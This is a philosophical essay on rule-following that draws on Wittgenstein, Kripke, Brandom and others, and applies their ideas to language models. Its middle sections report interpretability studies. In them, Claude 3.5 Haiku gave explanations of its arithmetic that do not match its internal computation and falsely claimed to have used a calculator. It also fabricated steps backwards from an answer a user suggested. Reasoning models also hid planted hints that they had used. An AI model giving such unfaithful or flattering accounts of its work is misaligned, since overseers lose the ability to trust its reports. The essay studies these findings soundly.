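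Wittgenstein replies with two cases in which a drug separates the feeling of reading from the ability. In one, a fluent reader correctly reads out a text she has never seen, but feels as if she is reciting it from memory. It would be odd to conclude that she wasn't reading. In the other, a man looks at marks that may belong to no alphabet and makes sounds with all the sensations of reading. People would disagree about whether he is reading. But suppose he reads five marks as A B O V E, then reads them as E V O B A when their order is reversed, and keeps to the same values in further tests. We would then be inclined to say that he has made up an alphabet and is reading by it. His consistency changes our judgement, although his sensations may have stayed the same.

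The case of the pupil learning to read, where nobody can pick out the first word he read, supports the same conclusion. Wittgenstein allows that if "reading" meant a certain experience of passing from marks to sounds, the pupil could tell us at which word he first had it. But when we use "reading" in the ordinary way, the question of which word he read first has no answer, so the word doesn't ordinarily stand for that experience.

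In §169, Wittgenstein objects to the claim that readers can feel the letters guiding them, because we usually establish causes by experiment, not by feeling them. Being guided also has no single characteristic feeling. In §172, he compares being led blindfolded by the hand, responding to a dance partner's slightest pressure, and following a track across a field, and asks what these experiences have in common.

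These arguments show that no particular experience is necessary or sufficient for following a rule, but not that experience is irrelevant. The man reciting Russian can tell that he is cheating before anyone tests him, and this sense is excellent evidence that he can't read the text. It is a symptom of his inability to read it, as a sore throat is a symptom of angina.

The arguments also leave room for other kinds of awareness. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) describes Hannah Ginsborg's proposal that someone continuing a series must be disposed to go on in a certain way and must also take each step to be correct in light of what she did before. Ginsborg thinks this attitude distinguishes people from automata. A sceptic can ask why the attitude is about correctness and not "quorrectness", which is the same as correctness until some future date. Ginsborg replies that correctness is a special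 case, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more. The attitude also can't determine which rule a person is following, since Wittgenstein's pupil took 1004 to be correct. On Ginsborg's account, the dispositions determine which rule it is.

### Acting on an intention

Intentions look more promising than feelings because a later action can carry out an intention or fail to. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) uses the term "Intention View" for the view that people follow a rule by forming an intention to keep to a pattern and then acting on it. Crispin Wright defended this view as an answer to Kripke.

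Boghossian imagines a man who resolves to answer every email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. When he replies to one at once, the rule is his reason. If a malicious scientist had programmed his brain to send the replies, they would still occur because of a rule, but the rule would be the scientist's. Boghossian treats calculators similarly. A calculator gives the answers it does because its makers programmed the rule for addition into it, but the rule isn't its reason for giving them. He therefore says it follows the rule only in a weaker, "subpersonal" sense.

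Intentions are often general, and the one about email covers messages that nobody has written yet. This is the view's reply to Kripke's complaint that a finite mind can't contain a rule for endlessly many cases. Kripke would ask what makes an intention one to add rather than to quadd. Boghossian answers that this is a problem for the view only if thoughts get their content from our following rules. He thinks they don't, because nobody follows rules, in the sense that involves reasons, for using whatever symbols her brain may contain. This defence takes the content of intentions for granted, so it can't also explain that content.

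The view also doesn't seem to fit every case. People observe rules of morality and etiquette that they can't state with any precision, and it is controversial whether their moral conduct follows Kantian principles, consequentialist ones or a confused mixture. If they were acting on intentions to follow these rules, they would presumably know what the rules are.

Boghossian's main objection is that applying an intention already requires following a rule. The man with the email has to reason like this:

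1. Intention: if an email calls for an answer, answer it as soon as it arrives.
2. Belief: this email has just arrived, and it calls for an answer.
3. Conclusion: answer it now.

He infers the third line from the first two, and inferring apparently means following a rule, in this case "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". According to the Intention View, he follows that rule by intending to conform to it. But then he must infer what this new intention requires of him here, which means following a rule again. This regress has no end, so he would never reply.

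Boghossian concludes that, at the most basic level, accepting a rule can't consist in having an intention or any other state that represents what the rule requires. He doesn't think it can be a disposition either, because accepting a rule explains why someone is disposed to act as it requires, and nothing can explain itself. He suggests that we might have to treat acting on a rule as something basic that doesn't involve inference, though he isn't sure this makes sense.

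Wright later saw a related problem with the second line. In *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (2007), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he considers the most basic uses of words. Suppose a speaker's rule is to call something "red" if it is red. To apply it, she must first judge that the thing is red, so she must already have the concept that her use of the word was supposed to give her. Wright takes Wittgenstein to have refuted the idea that such concepts come before language, and concludes that nothing really guides us in the basic case. Wright (2012) distinguishes this difficulty from the one raised by Kripke's sceptic, who asks which rule I used to follow. The regress begins when I ask what a rule I already grasp requires of me here.

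Alexander Miller replies that a person with the right training goes from a rule to its application without any inference in between. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because the man with the email seems to take his intention and his belief as support for his conclusion. Reiland prefers to give up the claim that every inference follows a rule, since people rarely consult rules of logic when they infer. This seems the most plausible way out, but we still need an account of how people infer.

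The regress shows that acting on an intention depends on abilities that can't all consist in further intentions. The man with the email may still have an intention, and it may still be his reason for replying. Having an intention is therefore a good ground for saying that someone follows a rule, but a fluent reader or adder may follow one without ever having formed an intention.

### The authority of a person's answer

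When someone says which rule she is following, we usually take her word for it. Wright finds this puzzling because people know their own intentions immediately and reliably, even though intentions have no characteristic feel and, like dispositions, have to fit what the person says and does later.

In Boghossian's example, Doron says that he wants to play chess. We believe him, even if he didn't go through all the rules in his mind as he spoke. If he then shows that he doesn't understand the rules, we no longer accept that he wanted to play chess. His statement, like regular behaviour, is a ground for judgement that further evidence can defeat.

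Wright proposed that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, so she isn't reporting an existing fact. Boghossian objects that the judgement must itself have a content, which can't depend on a further judgement, though he admits that his objection isn't decisive. Part of the explanation may simply be that a cashier who says she rounds every price down is often also telling us what she means to do, and she can make her statement true by doing it.

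A person has more authority about what she was calculating than about how she got the answer. If she says she added 36 and 59, we would need a strong reason to doubt it. If she says she remembered the sum of 6 and 9 rather than counting it out, she could more easily be wrong, because this is a claim about what produced the answer.

### "I carried the 1"

Anthropic's researchers compared the method a model stated with the one that produced its answer. After tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they asked it for the sum in one word, and it gave 95. When they asked how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace of its answer showed the same two routes as before, one producing a rough estimate and the other the last digit.

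They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition from texts where people explain it, mostly by describing the school method. It separately learned to add, and nothing required its method of adding to match those explanations.

The statement correctly justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95. It is mostly wrong as a description of what the model did, although the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The example shows that a model can give a correct answer and state a correct rule for it while computing the answer in another way, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

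### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help produce the answer, as carried digits help a child do a sum on paper.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions such text must meet to show how a model reached its answer. The text should be enough to determine the answer, it should include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it should change the answer. If the prompt affects the answer in a way that bypasses the text, the text may look convincing and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

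Researchers can test this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the hints that models used appeared in their reasoning in only a minority of cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20 per cent for reasoning models in experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, in which three reasoning models mentioned the hint substantially more often than models without reasoning training, but that study used only one kind of hint.

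These tests show that the reasoning left something out, not that the steps it included were false. To test the steps themselves, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. This may be why Qwen3-32B so often wrote wrong steps for a sum and still got it right.

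The Anthropic researchers also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written calculations with traces of its activity. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it working out the root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, although their method could have missed one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote calculations that led to those instead.

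Researchers can also treat a stated rule as a prediction, by changing a fact that the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this test and suggests training models to pass it. A model that passed would be more predictable, which is valuable in itself. But Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would pass whenever Claude got the sum right, because carrying the 1 gives the same sum as the method Claude actually uses. The test can therefore show that a model's behaviour matches its stated rule, but not that the rule describes the process behind the behaviour.

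### Whether models can report their internal states

A report can be true without depending on the state it describes. For example, a language model may correctly report that it is a transformer because it was trained to do so. Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by intervening on that state.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. In one case, he recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it said it noticed nothing. It detected the injection before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred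 it from its own words. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that they may have invented the other details they gave.

Lindsey also requires that a model register its state *as* a state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, because making "love" more likely doesn't supply the answer. Lindsey regards passing this test as only indirect evidence that the model has registered its state.

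Another of Lindsey's experiments addresses intention more directly. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it described the word as intended, even though he had chosen it. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier state and not just on the text.

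In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that experiments of this kind demonstrate introspection. In one earlier type of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, but Singh and colleagues found that classifiers with access only to the input did equally well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their states, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may just have noticed that something was odd.

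*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers part of this objection. It describes a task in which researchers change a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same. The model's reports also change, so the text can't be the cause. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but it doesn't show that models can generally tell an internal disturbance from an unusual input.

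Other results are just as mixed. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their verdicts matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models'. Even a model that always detected an injected concept might not know how it adds, just as someone can notice a tune in her head without knowing how she recognised it.

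### Whether people do better

People also explain their behaviour wrongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares the models' explanations with a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People instead explain their choices using common beliefs about what makes people choose things, so an observer with the same beliefs could have given the same explanation. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 fits this description well.

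Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this conclusion was too sweeping. The effect of position shows up only when one compares many choices, which a shopper who chooses once can't do. They thought it more useful to ask when people have access to their mental processes than whether they do. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report more reliably when they think aloud during a task, saying what they are attending to, than when they explain their reasons afterwards.

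These replies make the human case look better for some rules than for others. Someone adding two ten-digit numbers on paper attends to each carry and writes it down, so we have good reason to believe her when she says that she carried the 1. In this respect she is like a model whose written steps lead to its answer. When an adult sees 36 + 59 and says "95" at once, we have less reason to trust her explanation. She may just be explaining addition the way she was taught when she says that she carried the 1, and she might be no better placed than Claude to know whether she did.

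## Correction and shared practice

An adult who sees 36 + 59 and says "85" has made a mistake, and she will usually admit it once somebody points it out. She can admit it even if she doesn't know how she got the answer. Many philosophers think this readiness is better evidence of whether she follows the rule than anything that went on in her head. They hold that a person follows a rule only if departing from it counts as a mistake on her part. This distinguishes rules from laws of nature. A manager corrects a cashier who departs from the rule about rounding, but when a planet departs from its predicted orbit, astronomers look for something they overlooked or revise the theory.

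### Telling a mistake from an odd move

In §54 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers a game that newcomers learn by watching, with rules that are neither listed nor used in teaching. An observer can read the rules off the play, as if they were natural laws. But then it is hard to see how he could tell when a player breaks one, because an odd move might only show that the rule is more complicated than he thought. Wittgenstein answers that the players' behaviour contains characteristic signs of a mistake. For example, an onlooker can recognise that someone is correcting a slip of the tongue even without knowing the language.

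When a person writes 85, frowns, crosses it out and writes 95, we can tell that 85 was a slip before we know which rule she is following. With networks, we seemed to need to know the rule first. Her correction doesn't prove that the rule is addition, since people with deviant rules make slips too. Wittgenstein's pupil might write 1006 after 1000, cross it out and put 1004. We would learn that he was trying to get something right and that 1006 was a slip.

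### What a signpost requires

Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret any instruction. Wittgenstein had already considered this in §§198–201, where he imagines someone objecting that whatever a person does accords with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein replies that it would then also conflict with the rule on some other interpretation, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

Suppose a walker comes to a signpost and wonders whether to go towards the tip of the arrow or towards its tail. A notice that says "follow the tip" might help him, but he could also read the notice in more than one way. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that is shown in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

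Most walkers follow a signpost without wondering about the arrow, because they learned to go where signposts point. An objector says that this explains only what causes them to turn left, not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also said that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In §202 he calls following a rule a practice. He adds that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, and that nobody can follow a rule "privately" because that difference would then disappear.

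One of Wittgenstein's examples shows how much custom contributes to our calling something a game. Two members of a tribe that has no games sit at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess. We would say that they were playing chess. Now suppose that they yell and stamp instead, and that suitable rules would translate the noises into the same game. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to call this a game. The translation doesn't justify calling it one, because with enough ingenuity we could find a translation for almost any series of noises. We would have better grounds if the two treated one yell as a legal move and objected to another.

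Wittgenstein's readers have given very different accounts of what a practice is and how it makes a step right or wrong.

### Agreement with a community

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when we may say that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer is that we may say Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones. Jones may make mistakes as long as he seems to share our procedure, but an answer like 5 to 68 + 57 is too bizarre to count as a mistake of that kind. The criterion is therefore agreement with what other people are inclined to say. They don't need a further rule to guide their answers, but if they didn't mostly agree, there would be no practice for Jones to join.

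The obvious objection is that a whole community can be wrong. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and his digits were generally accepted for about seventy years before anyone noticed that they were wrong from the 528th place on.

Kripke has a reply to this, since he denies that the correct answer to a sum is by definition the one that nearly everyone would give. His account concerns when we may say that someone means addition, and we may say this of Shanks, who made a mistake in a procedure he shared with others. They found the mistake by calculating, as Shanks himself might have done. In §241 Wittgenstein likewise rejects the suggestion that human agreement decides what is true. He writes that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say in it is true or false.

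An error that nobody would ever correct is more troublesome. Boghossian points out that if one man mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, everyone else may make the same mistake. If "correct" meant "what the community is disposed to say", the theory would have the same trouble accounting for mistakes as a theory based on one person's dispositions. Kripke avoids this by offering no theory of what correctness is, but this creates another problem. "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule. If there are no facts about whether anyone follows a rule, there is no fact about whether we follow this one, so we can't explain the value of the practice by saying that we follow it.

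The community view therefore faces serious problems as an answer to the sceptic. It still describes fairly well how teachers and employers decide whether someone can add. They can use agreement as a defeasible criterion without holding that being right consists only in agreement.

### A practice that needs no foundation

John McDowell (1984) objects to a related reading of Wittgenstein by Crispin Wright, on which an individual can be wrong by the community's standard but the community as a whole has no further standard to meet. McDowell thinks this would undermine far more than a mistaken picture of mathematics, because if no standard exists beyond what we agree on, it is hard to say that anything is true whether or not we agree on it. He calls this a kind of idealism and hesitates to attribute it to Wittgenstein, who wrote that everyone would agree to any thesis in philosophy.

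On McDowell's own reading, the paradox arises only if we assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can determine which actions accord with it. A walker brought up with signposts sees that one points left without having to interpret it. If we describe him merely as a body that moves in response to painted wood, we leave out the sign's meaning, and we can't get it back by adding more bodies that move the same way. For McDowell, the criterion is participation in a practice, which we have to describe in terms that already involve rules and meaning. When Wittgenstein says in §217 that his justifications have run out and his spade is turned, McDowell takes him to mean that nothing more basic explains how people follow rules.

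Some critics object that this brings back platonism, here the view that a rule by itself has already settled every step. Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, is impressed by this objection but does not think it forces us to accept the community view. There is also a practical difficulty. McDowell holds that people who share a language can hear what someone means in her words, without working it out from the sounds. That seems right about a neighbour, but many people hear meaning just as directly in a language model's output, and we wanted to use the criterion to decide whether they are right to do so.

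### Treating one another as right or wrong

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom wants to avoid two mistakes about rules. The first is to think that an action is correct only if it fits an explicit rule. People can also apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so each rule would need another rule for applying it, without end. The second is to identify the rule with a regularity in what people do. Any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities and breaks many others, so this gives no reason to count one departure rather than another as a mistake.

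Brandom starts from what people do when they treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree. The others beat anyone who goes in without one. The rule exists in this practice before anybody has put it into words. Speech is more complicated but works in a similar way. A woman who says there is a dog in the garden commits herself to there being an animal there. Others may ask what entitles her to say so, and if she can't answer, they stop relying on her word.

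The beatings are also behaviour, so they too fit many regularities. The villagers may be beating people who lack a leaf, or people who lack a leaf before the year 2100. Brandom answers that a beating can itself be correct or incorrect, since the villagers may beat the wrong man. His account therefore has norms at every level. It tries to explain meaning in terms of norms, but does not try to explain the norms in purely physical or psychological terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt that even this explanation of meaning will work. If we knew exactly which noises people were committed and entitled to make, that pattern might still fit more than one account of what the noises mean.

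Brandom may have no answer to Kripke's sceptic, but he explains why the yelling and stamping seemed to fall short of a game. By his criterion, an explorer should watch both the moves people make and how others respond to odd ones.

### The child who insists on 42

Brandom's norms come from what people do to one another. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, uses a single child to illustrate the attitude she thinks distinguishes people from automata. The child has learned to count by twos from hearing other people do it, as children learn to count by ones. Nobody has told her to add 2, and she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" She counts up to 40 and confidently goes on with 42. When someone asks whether she should have said 43 instead, she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next.

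Ginsborg accepts that the child thinks 42 is the appropriate thing to say after what she has said so far. The child thinks this without having in mind any rule that 42 fits. Similarly, a child sorting green things into a box may feel that the green spoon belongs there and the blue one doesn't, before she has the concept of green.

A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things. Ginsborg allows that the same kind of cause may explain what the parrot and the child do. Both have had some training, and both naturally tend to go on from it in a particular way. Unlike the parrot, the child also has a sense of what is appropriate, but this sense doesn't explain why she says 42. That answer strikes her as right because she is naturally inclined to give it.

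Ginsborg rejects the suggestion that the child already grasps the rule "add 2" but can't put it into words. If that were so, practice in counting would help her to display her grasp of the rule, but could not be how she came to have it. If she acquired only what the parrot acquires, it would be just as hard to see how the practice brought her any closer to the rule. A representation of "add 2" in her brain that she can't consult might cause her to say 42, but it can't be her ground for thinking that 42 is right. The same would be true of the mechanisms that researchers have found in networks that add.

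Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that there is no stable middle position, because Ginsborg's view turns into either ordinary dispositionalism or a view like McDowell's, on which we can't explain meaning in more basic terms. It is indeed unclear what makes 42 appropriate, rather than just seeming so to the child. If her inclinations settle it, she can't be inclined to make a mistake, and if something else does, Ginsborg needs to explain what. But Ginsborg's description of the child is plausible either way, and it suggests that people can treat a step as right or wrong before they can state or even grasp the rule.

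### A person alone on an island

If following a rule requires a community, someone isolated from birth can't do it. In 1954 A. J. Ayer imagined an infant Crusoe who grows up alone on an island and invents words for what he finds there. It seems he could use them correctly on some days and incorrectly on others.

Wittgenstein does not clearly deny that one person alone could follow a rule. In §199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks whether only one person could follow a rule, and only once in his life. He then rules out a rule's being followed on only one occasion, which leaves room for one person to follow it on many occasions. Kripke also allows that we can call Robinson Crusoe a rule-follower, but says that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. This reply is surprisingly generous, because we could do the same for a pocket calculator whose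 answers agree with ours.

Verheggen distinguishes two ways language might depend on other people. A speaker might have to mean by her words what some community means by them, or she might only need to have communicated with someone using some of her words. Verheggen defends the second, weaker claim, building on Donald Davidson's work. She argues that a person must be aware that she could be mistaken in order to have standards, and that this awareness can come only from talking with another person about things in a world they share. The two speakers must be able to disagree, but they don't have to use words in the same way.

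Suppose, though, that a woman alone on an island cuts a notch in a stick every morning and also puts a pebble in a pot. One evening she counts 30 notches and 31 pebbles. She looks troubled, counts again, remembers a morning when she was ill, and cuts the missing notch. She had thought she was keeping to her rule, and she found out she wasn't. Her case therefore meets the requirement in §202 that thinking one is following a rule be different from following it. An observer watching her that evening would also see the signs that §54 describes.

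Verheggen could reply that we have assumed that the woman is aware of having gone wrong, when we have described only a habit of making two collections match. Perhaps, too, no human being could develop such habits without other people, but that would be a fact about how people learn. It would not show that being answerable to a rule *consists* in anything other people do. The example makes it plausible that correction matters more than the number of people involved, and that a community matters mainly because other people are good at catching our mistakes.

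### Whether training is correction

The word "correction" covers several things, all of which a human adult can usually do or undergo. A mechanic who replaces a worn gear in a machine that adds 2 corrects the machine from outside. A thermostat corrects its own output when it turns the heating down because the room is too warm. Unlike the machine and the thermostat, a woman who crosses out 85 because it isn't the sum of 36 and 59 recognises a standard that her answer failed to meet.

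A neural network is corrected from outside during training, without needing to register that anything was wrong. Wittgenstein describes the early stages of teaching in rather similar terms. In §5 he says that a child learns to talk by training, not by explanation. In §208 the pupil copies what the teacher does, and the teacher influences him by expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement.

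Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, use this comparison to suggest how developers could make AI systems do what people mean by their instructions. They argue that rules never fully determine how they are applied, and that people would constantly misunderstand one another without the constraints of shared training and life in groups. Adding more instructions has limited benefit. Someone who tells a system to store oranges as efficiently as possible may find that it squeezes them, and every exception he adds will leave others unmentioned. One of their proposals is that trainers should tell the machine only whether it carried out a command satisfactorily, without explaining why, because it could misunderstand the explanation too. The trainers should also differ in personality, social group and culture, and the machine should learn how their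 verdicts vary with these differences.

This might well produce more agreement between machines and people, but it leaves out the later stage of a human education, when the pupil starts to check other children's sums and catches the teacher in a mistake. Training can explain how a system came to act in accord with a rule, but we have to examine what training produced to find out whether the system also recognises the rule as a standard.

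Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya doubt that machines can go that far. They hold that machines follow rules "mechanically", by processing symbols according to fixed formal procedures, whereas people can reassess a rule when something unforeseen happens. Suppose that in a chess tournament where each player has one minute per move, someone knocks over several pieces during his turn and puts them back. The rules don't specify whether that time counts. People can debate whether he used it to think about his move, and adapt the rule. On this view, machines need the relevant guidelines in advance, and they don't hesitate or disagree.

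That is a fair description of a program that checks whether chess moves are legal. A language model is a harder case because it learned from texts in which people argue about how to apply rules to new situations, and it can produce such arguments itself. The fact that every step inside the model is a fixed calculation doesn't settle whether it can reassess a rule, because we wouldn't say that the tournament officials had failed to reassess the rule if their neurons turned out to obey fixed laws.

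Ginsborg's child suggests a better test, since she keeps to 42 when an adult proposes 43. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't keep to the rule when it worked backwards from the answer a user had suggested. But keeping to an answer proves little on its own, since a pocket calculator will give 125 for 68 + 57 no matter who objects. We would have better evidence that a system treats the rule as its standard if it changed its answer in response to sound objections but not unsound ones, and if it found the same mistake in other people's work as in its own. A sceptic can rightly object that this is still only behaviour in accord with a rule, this time a rule for correcting, but teachers also have only behaviour to go on when they judge whether pupils follow a rule.

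### Signals between artificial agents

In most training, people supply the standard. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* describes a convention that arises without anyone teaching it. Two software agents have to cooperate on a task in episodes of ten steps. Each can observe only its own state but needs to know the other's, and they can communicate only by sending single tokens from a set of seven. The tokens mean nothing at the start, but through trial and error, with rewards for success at the task, the agents come to use them to convey their own states.

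The researchers also gave the agents an echo channel, which returned each message to its sender. The agents developed a circuit that detected when the echo differed from the message they were going to send. Since the researchers had built the channel, they devised controls to find out what the agents had learned for themselves. In one, the echo came from a different episode, so it looked normal but was unrelated to the current message. In another, both agents' tokens came back unlabelled and in random order. The researchers also measured how much an agent's message after a mismatch helped its partner.

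This resembles the slip of the tongue in §54. Similarly, in Lindsey's experiments, a language model said that a word he had inserted into its reply was an accident. The agents' circuit, however, compares the message sent with the message the agent selected, so it can detect that the wrong token was sent but not that the agent selected the wrong token for its state. A person can notice both kinds of error, for example by catching a slip of the tongue or by realising that they have misused a word for years.

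The agents' convention allows for the second kind of error in one sense, because an agent that used a token in a new way would mislead its partner and the pair would do worse. The agents also agree in their use of the tokens, roughly as Kripke's criterion requires. But Brandom would ask whether either agent ever treats the other's token as incorrect. In the experiment as described, the correction comes from rewards issued by a program that the researchers wrote.

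### Holding a position in a practice

*Asymmetric Communication*, which applies Brandom's ideas to language models, argues that a better circuit would make no difference, because all the normative activity in a conversation with a model is on the human side. People decide whether the output is correct, people are accountable for what happens as a result, and the output counts for something only once a person takes it up. Making a commitment means holding a position among others who can challenge and sanction one another, and who bear the consequences when they lose their entitlements. Because this is a matter of position, neither a model's behaviour, however capable the model, nor reports that depend on its internal states could show that it had met the requirement.

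This largely explains who is held responsible for a model's mistakes. If an accountant copies a wrong total from a model into a tax return, the tax office will pursue the accountant. Users may stop trusting the model, but it has no reputation to protect and no fine to pay. A model can also point out a user's mistake, so the paper's claim that only people enforce correctness needs qualifying. The model's correction has no effect until the user accepts it, but the same is true of a colleague's correction. The difference is that the colleague has to answer for her correction if it is wrong.

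Still, being accountable and following a rule seem to be different things. A stranger who plays faultless chess in a park may hold no position in any club or tournament. Her moves then earn no points, and nobody can penalise her, but she is following the rules of chess. The woman on the island seems to have been following her own rules in the same way.

The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. If a law did so tomorrow, and courts and employers began to hold a network to its word, it would be reasonable to say that the network could now make a contract, because contracts depend on such arrangements. But it would be odd to say that the network had only now begun to follow the rule for addition, when nothing about how it adds had changed. A defender of the paper could answer that a law is not enough, and that the network would have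 to take part in the practice by assessing others and responding to their challenges. But we could observe whether it did this, so behaviour would count as evidence after all.

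## Practical consequences as a criterion

A contract is a contract partly because signing it changes what the signers may do. Consequences may matter in a similar way for adding and measuring. When a grocer adds up a bill, the customer pays the total, and if the two could never agree on totals, the bill would be no use to either.

Philosophers have claimed that an activity counts as adding, measuring or giving partly because of what follows from it in people's lives, which makes these consequences a criterion. A separate claim is that we describe people as following rules because this helps us to predict and rely on one another. This usefulness is a reason for having the concept, but it doesn't tell us when the concept applies. Similarly, sailors need a word for shallow water because it helps them avoid running aground, but they find out whether water is shallow by measuring its depth.

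### A gift from one hand to the other

In §268 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks why his right hand can't give his left hand money. The right hand can put the money into the left and write a deed of gift, and the left hand can write a receipt. But the practical consequences of a gift would not follow. After an ordinary gift, the recipient can spend the money and the giver can't, whereas here the same man can spend it before and after.

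Moving money from one hand to the other can have practical consequences. Suppose the treasurer of a chess club holds the club's cash in her right hand and moves it to her left, where she keeps her own. She might be borrowing the money, taking back what the club owes her, or stealing it, and the difference lies partly in what the club may now demand of her. An individual gift, however, doesn't need lasting consequences. A boy who loses his birthday money on the way home still received a gift. The criterion therefore applies mainly to the practice of giving money, which would not exist if handing over money never affected who could spend it.

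In §258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a man who writes "S" in a calendar whenever he has a certain sensation. The man believes he has defined "S" by saying it to himself while attending to the sensation. Wittgenstein remarks in §260 that a note has a function, and that this one so far has none. He gives it one in §270, where the man discovers that a manometer shows his blood pressure rising whenever he has the sensation, so he can now tell that it is rising without the instrument.

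Wittgenstein adds that it no longer matters whether the man recognises the sensation correctly. If he regularly got it wrong, his predictions would be just as good. The usefulness of the entries therefore supports the rule "write S when your blood pressure is rising" but not the rule "write S when the same sensation returns". Wittgenstein may go too far in calling the supposed mistake a mere show, since a study of the man's nervous system might find two different states behind his entries. But as long as both states accompany rising blood pressure, the difference doesn't affect anything he uses the calendar for.

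### The wood-sellers

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein describes people who pile timber in heaps of varying height and charge for the area of ground each heap covers. They justify this by saying that whoever buys more timber must pay more.

Suppose the sellers charge 10 coins per square metre of ground the wood covers. Twelve cubic metres of wood piled 3 metres high cover 4 square metres and cost 40 coins. Spread out to a height of 1 metre, the same wood covers 12 square metres and costs 120. Wittgenstein imagines rearranging a pile like this to show the sellers that a buyer who pays more doesn't get more wood. This might convince them, but they might also answer that it is now a lot of wood and costs more, and the discussion would end there. In that case, he thinks, we should presumably say that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have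 a quite different system of payment.

David Cerbone, in a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), argues that because the sellers' words sound like ours, readers assume they are measuring quantity badly. He replaces "a lot of" with "plonk". A pile with a large base is "plonk wood", and a pile with a smaller base becomes "plonk wood" when somebody spreads it out. Nobody would assume from this that "plonk" means "more". It might mean "more valuable", perhaps for aesthetic or religious reasons. Cerbone concludes that we can't accuse the sellers of measuring incorrectly until we know that they are measuring, and that we know far too little about their lives to know that. The story doesn't mention what they do with the wood or how they sell anything else.

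As Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Barry Stroud had earlier read the example in a way that falls between the logician Gottlob Frege's view, on which the sellers must be insane, and a conventionalist view, on which they simply have an alternative way of calculating. Stroud thought that the sellers seem comprehensible at first but become less so the more we apply our own categories to them. The prices above support this. Anyone could buy the tall pile for 40 coins, spread it out and sell it for 120. If nobody ever does this, and nobody would mind if someone did, it becomes doubtful whether the coins are money.

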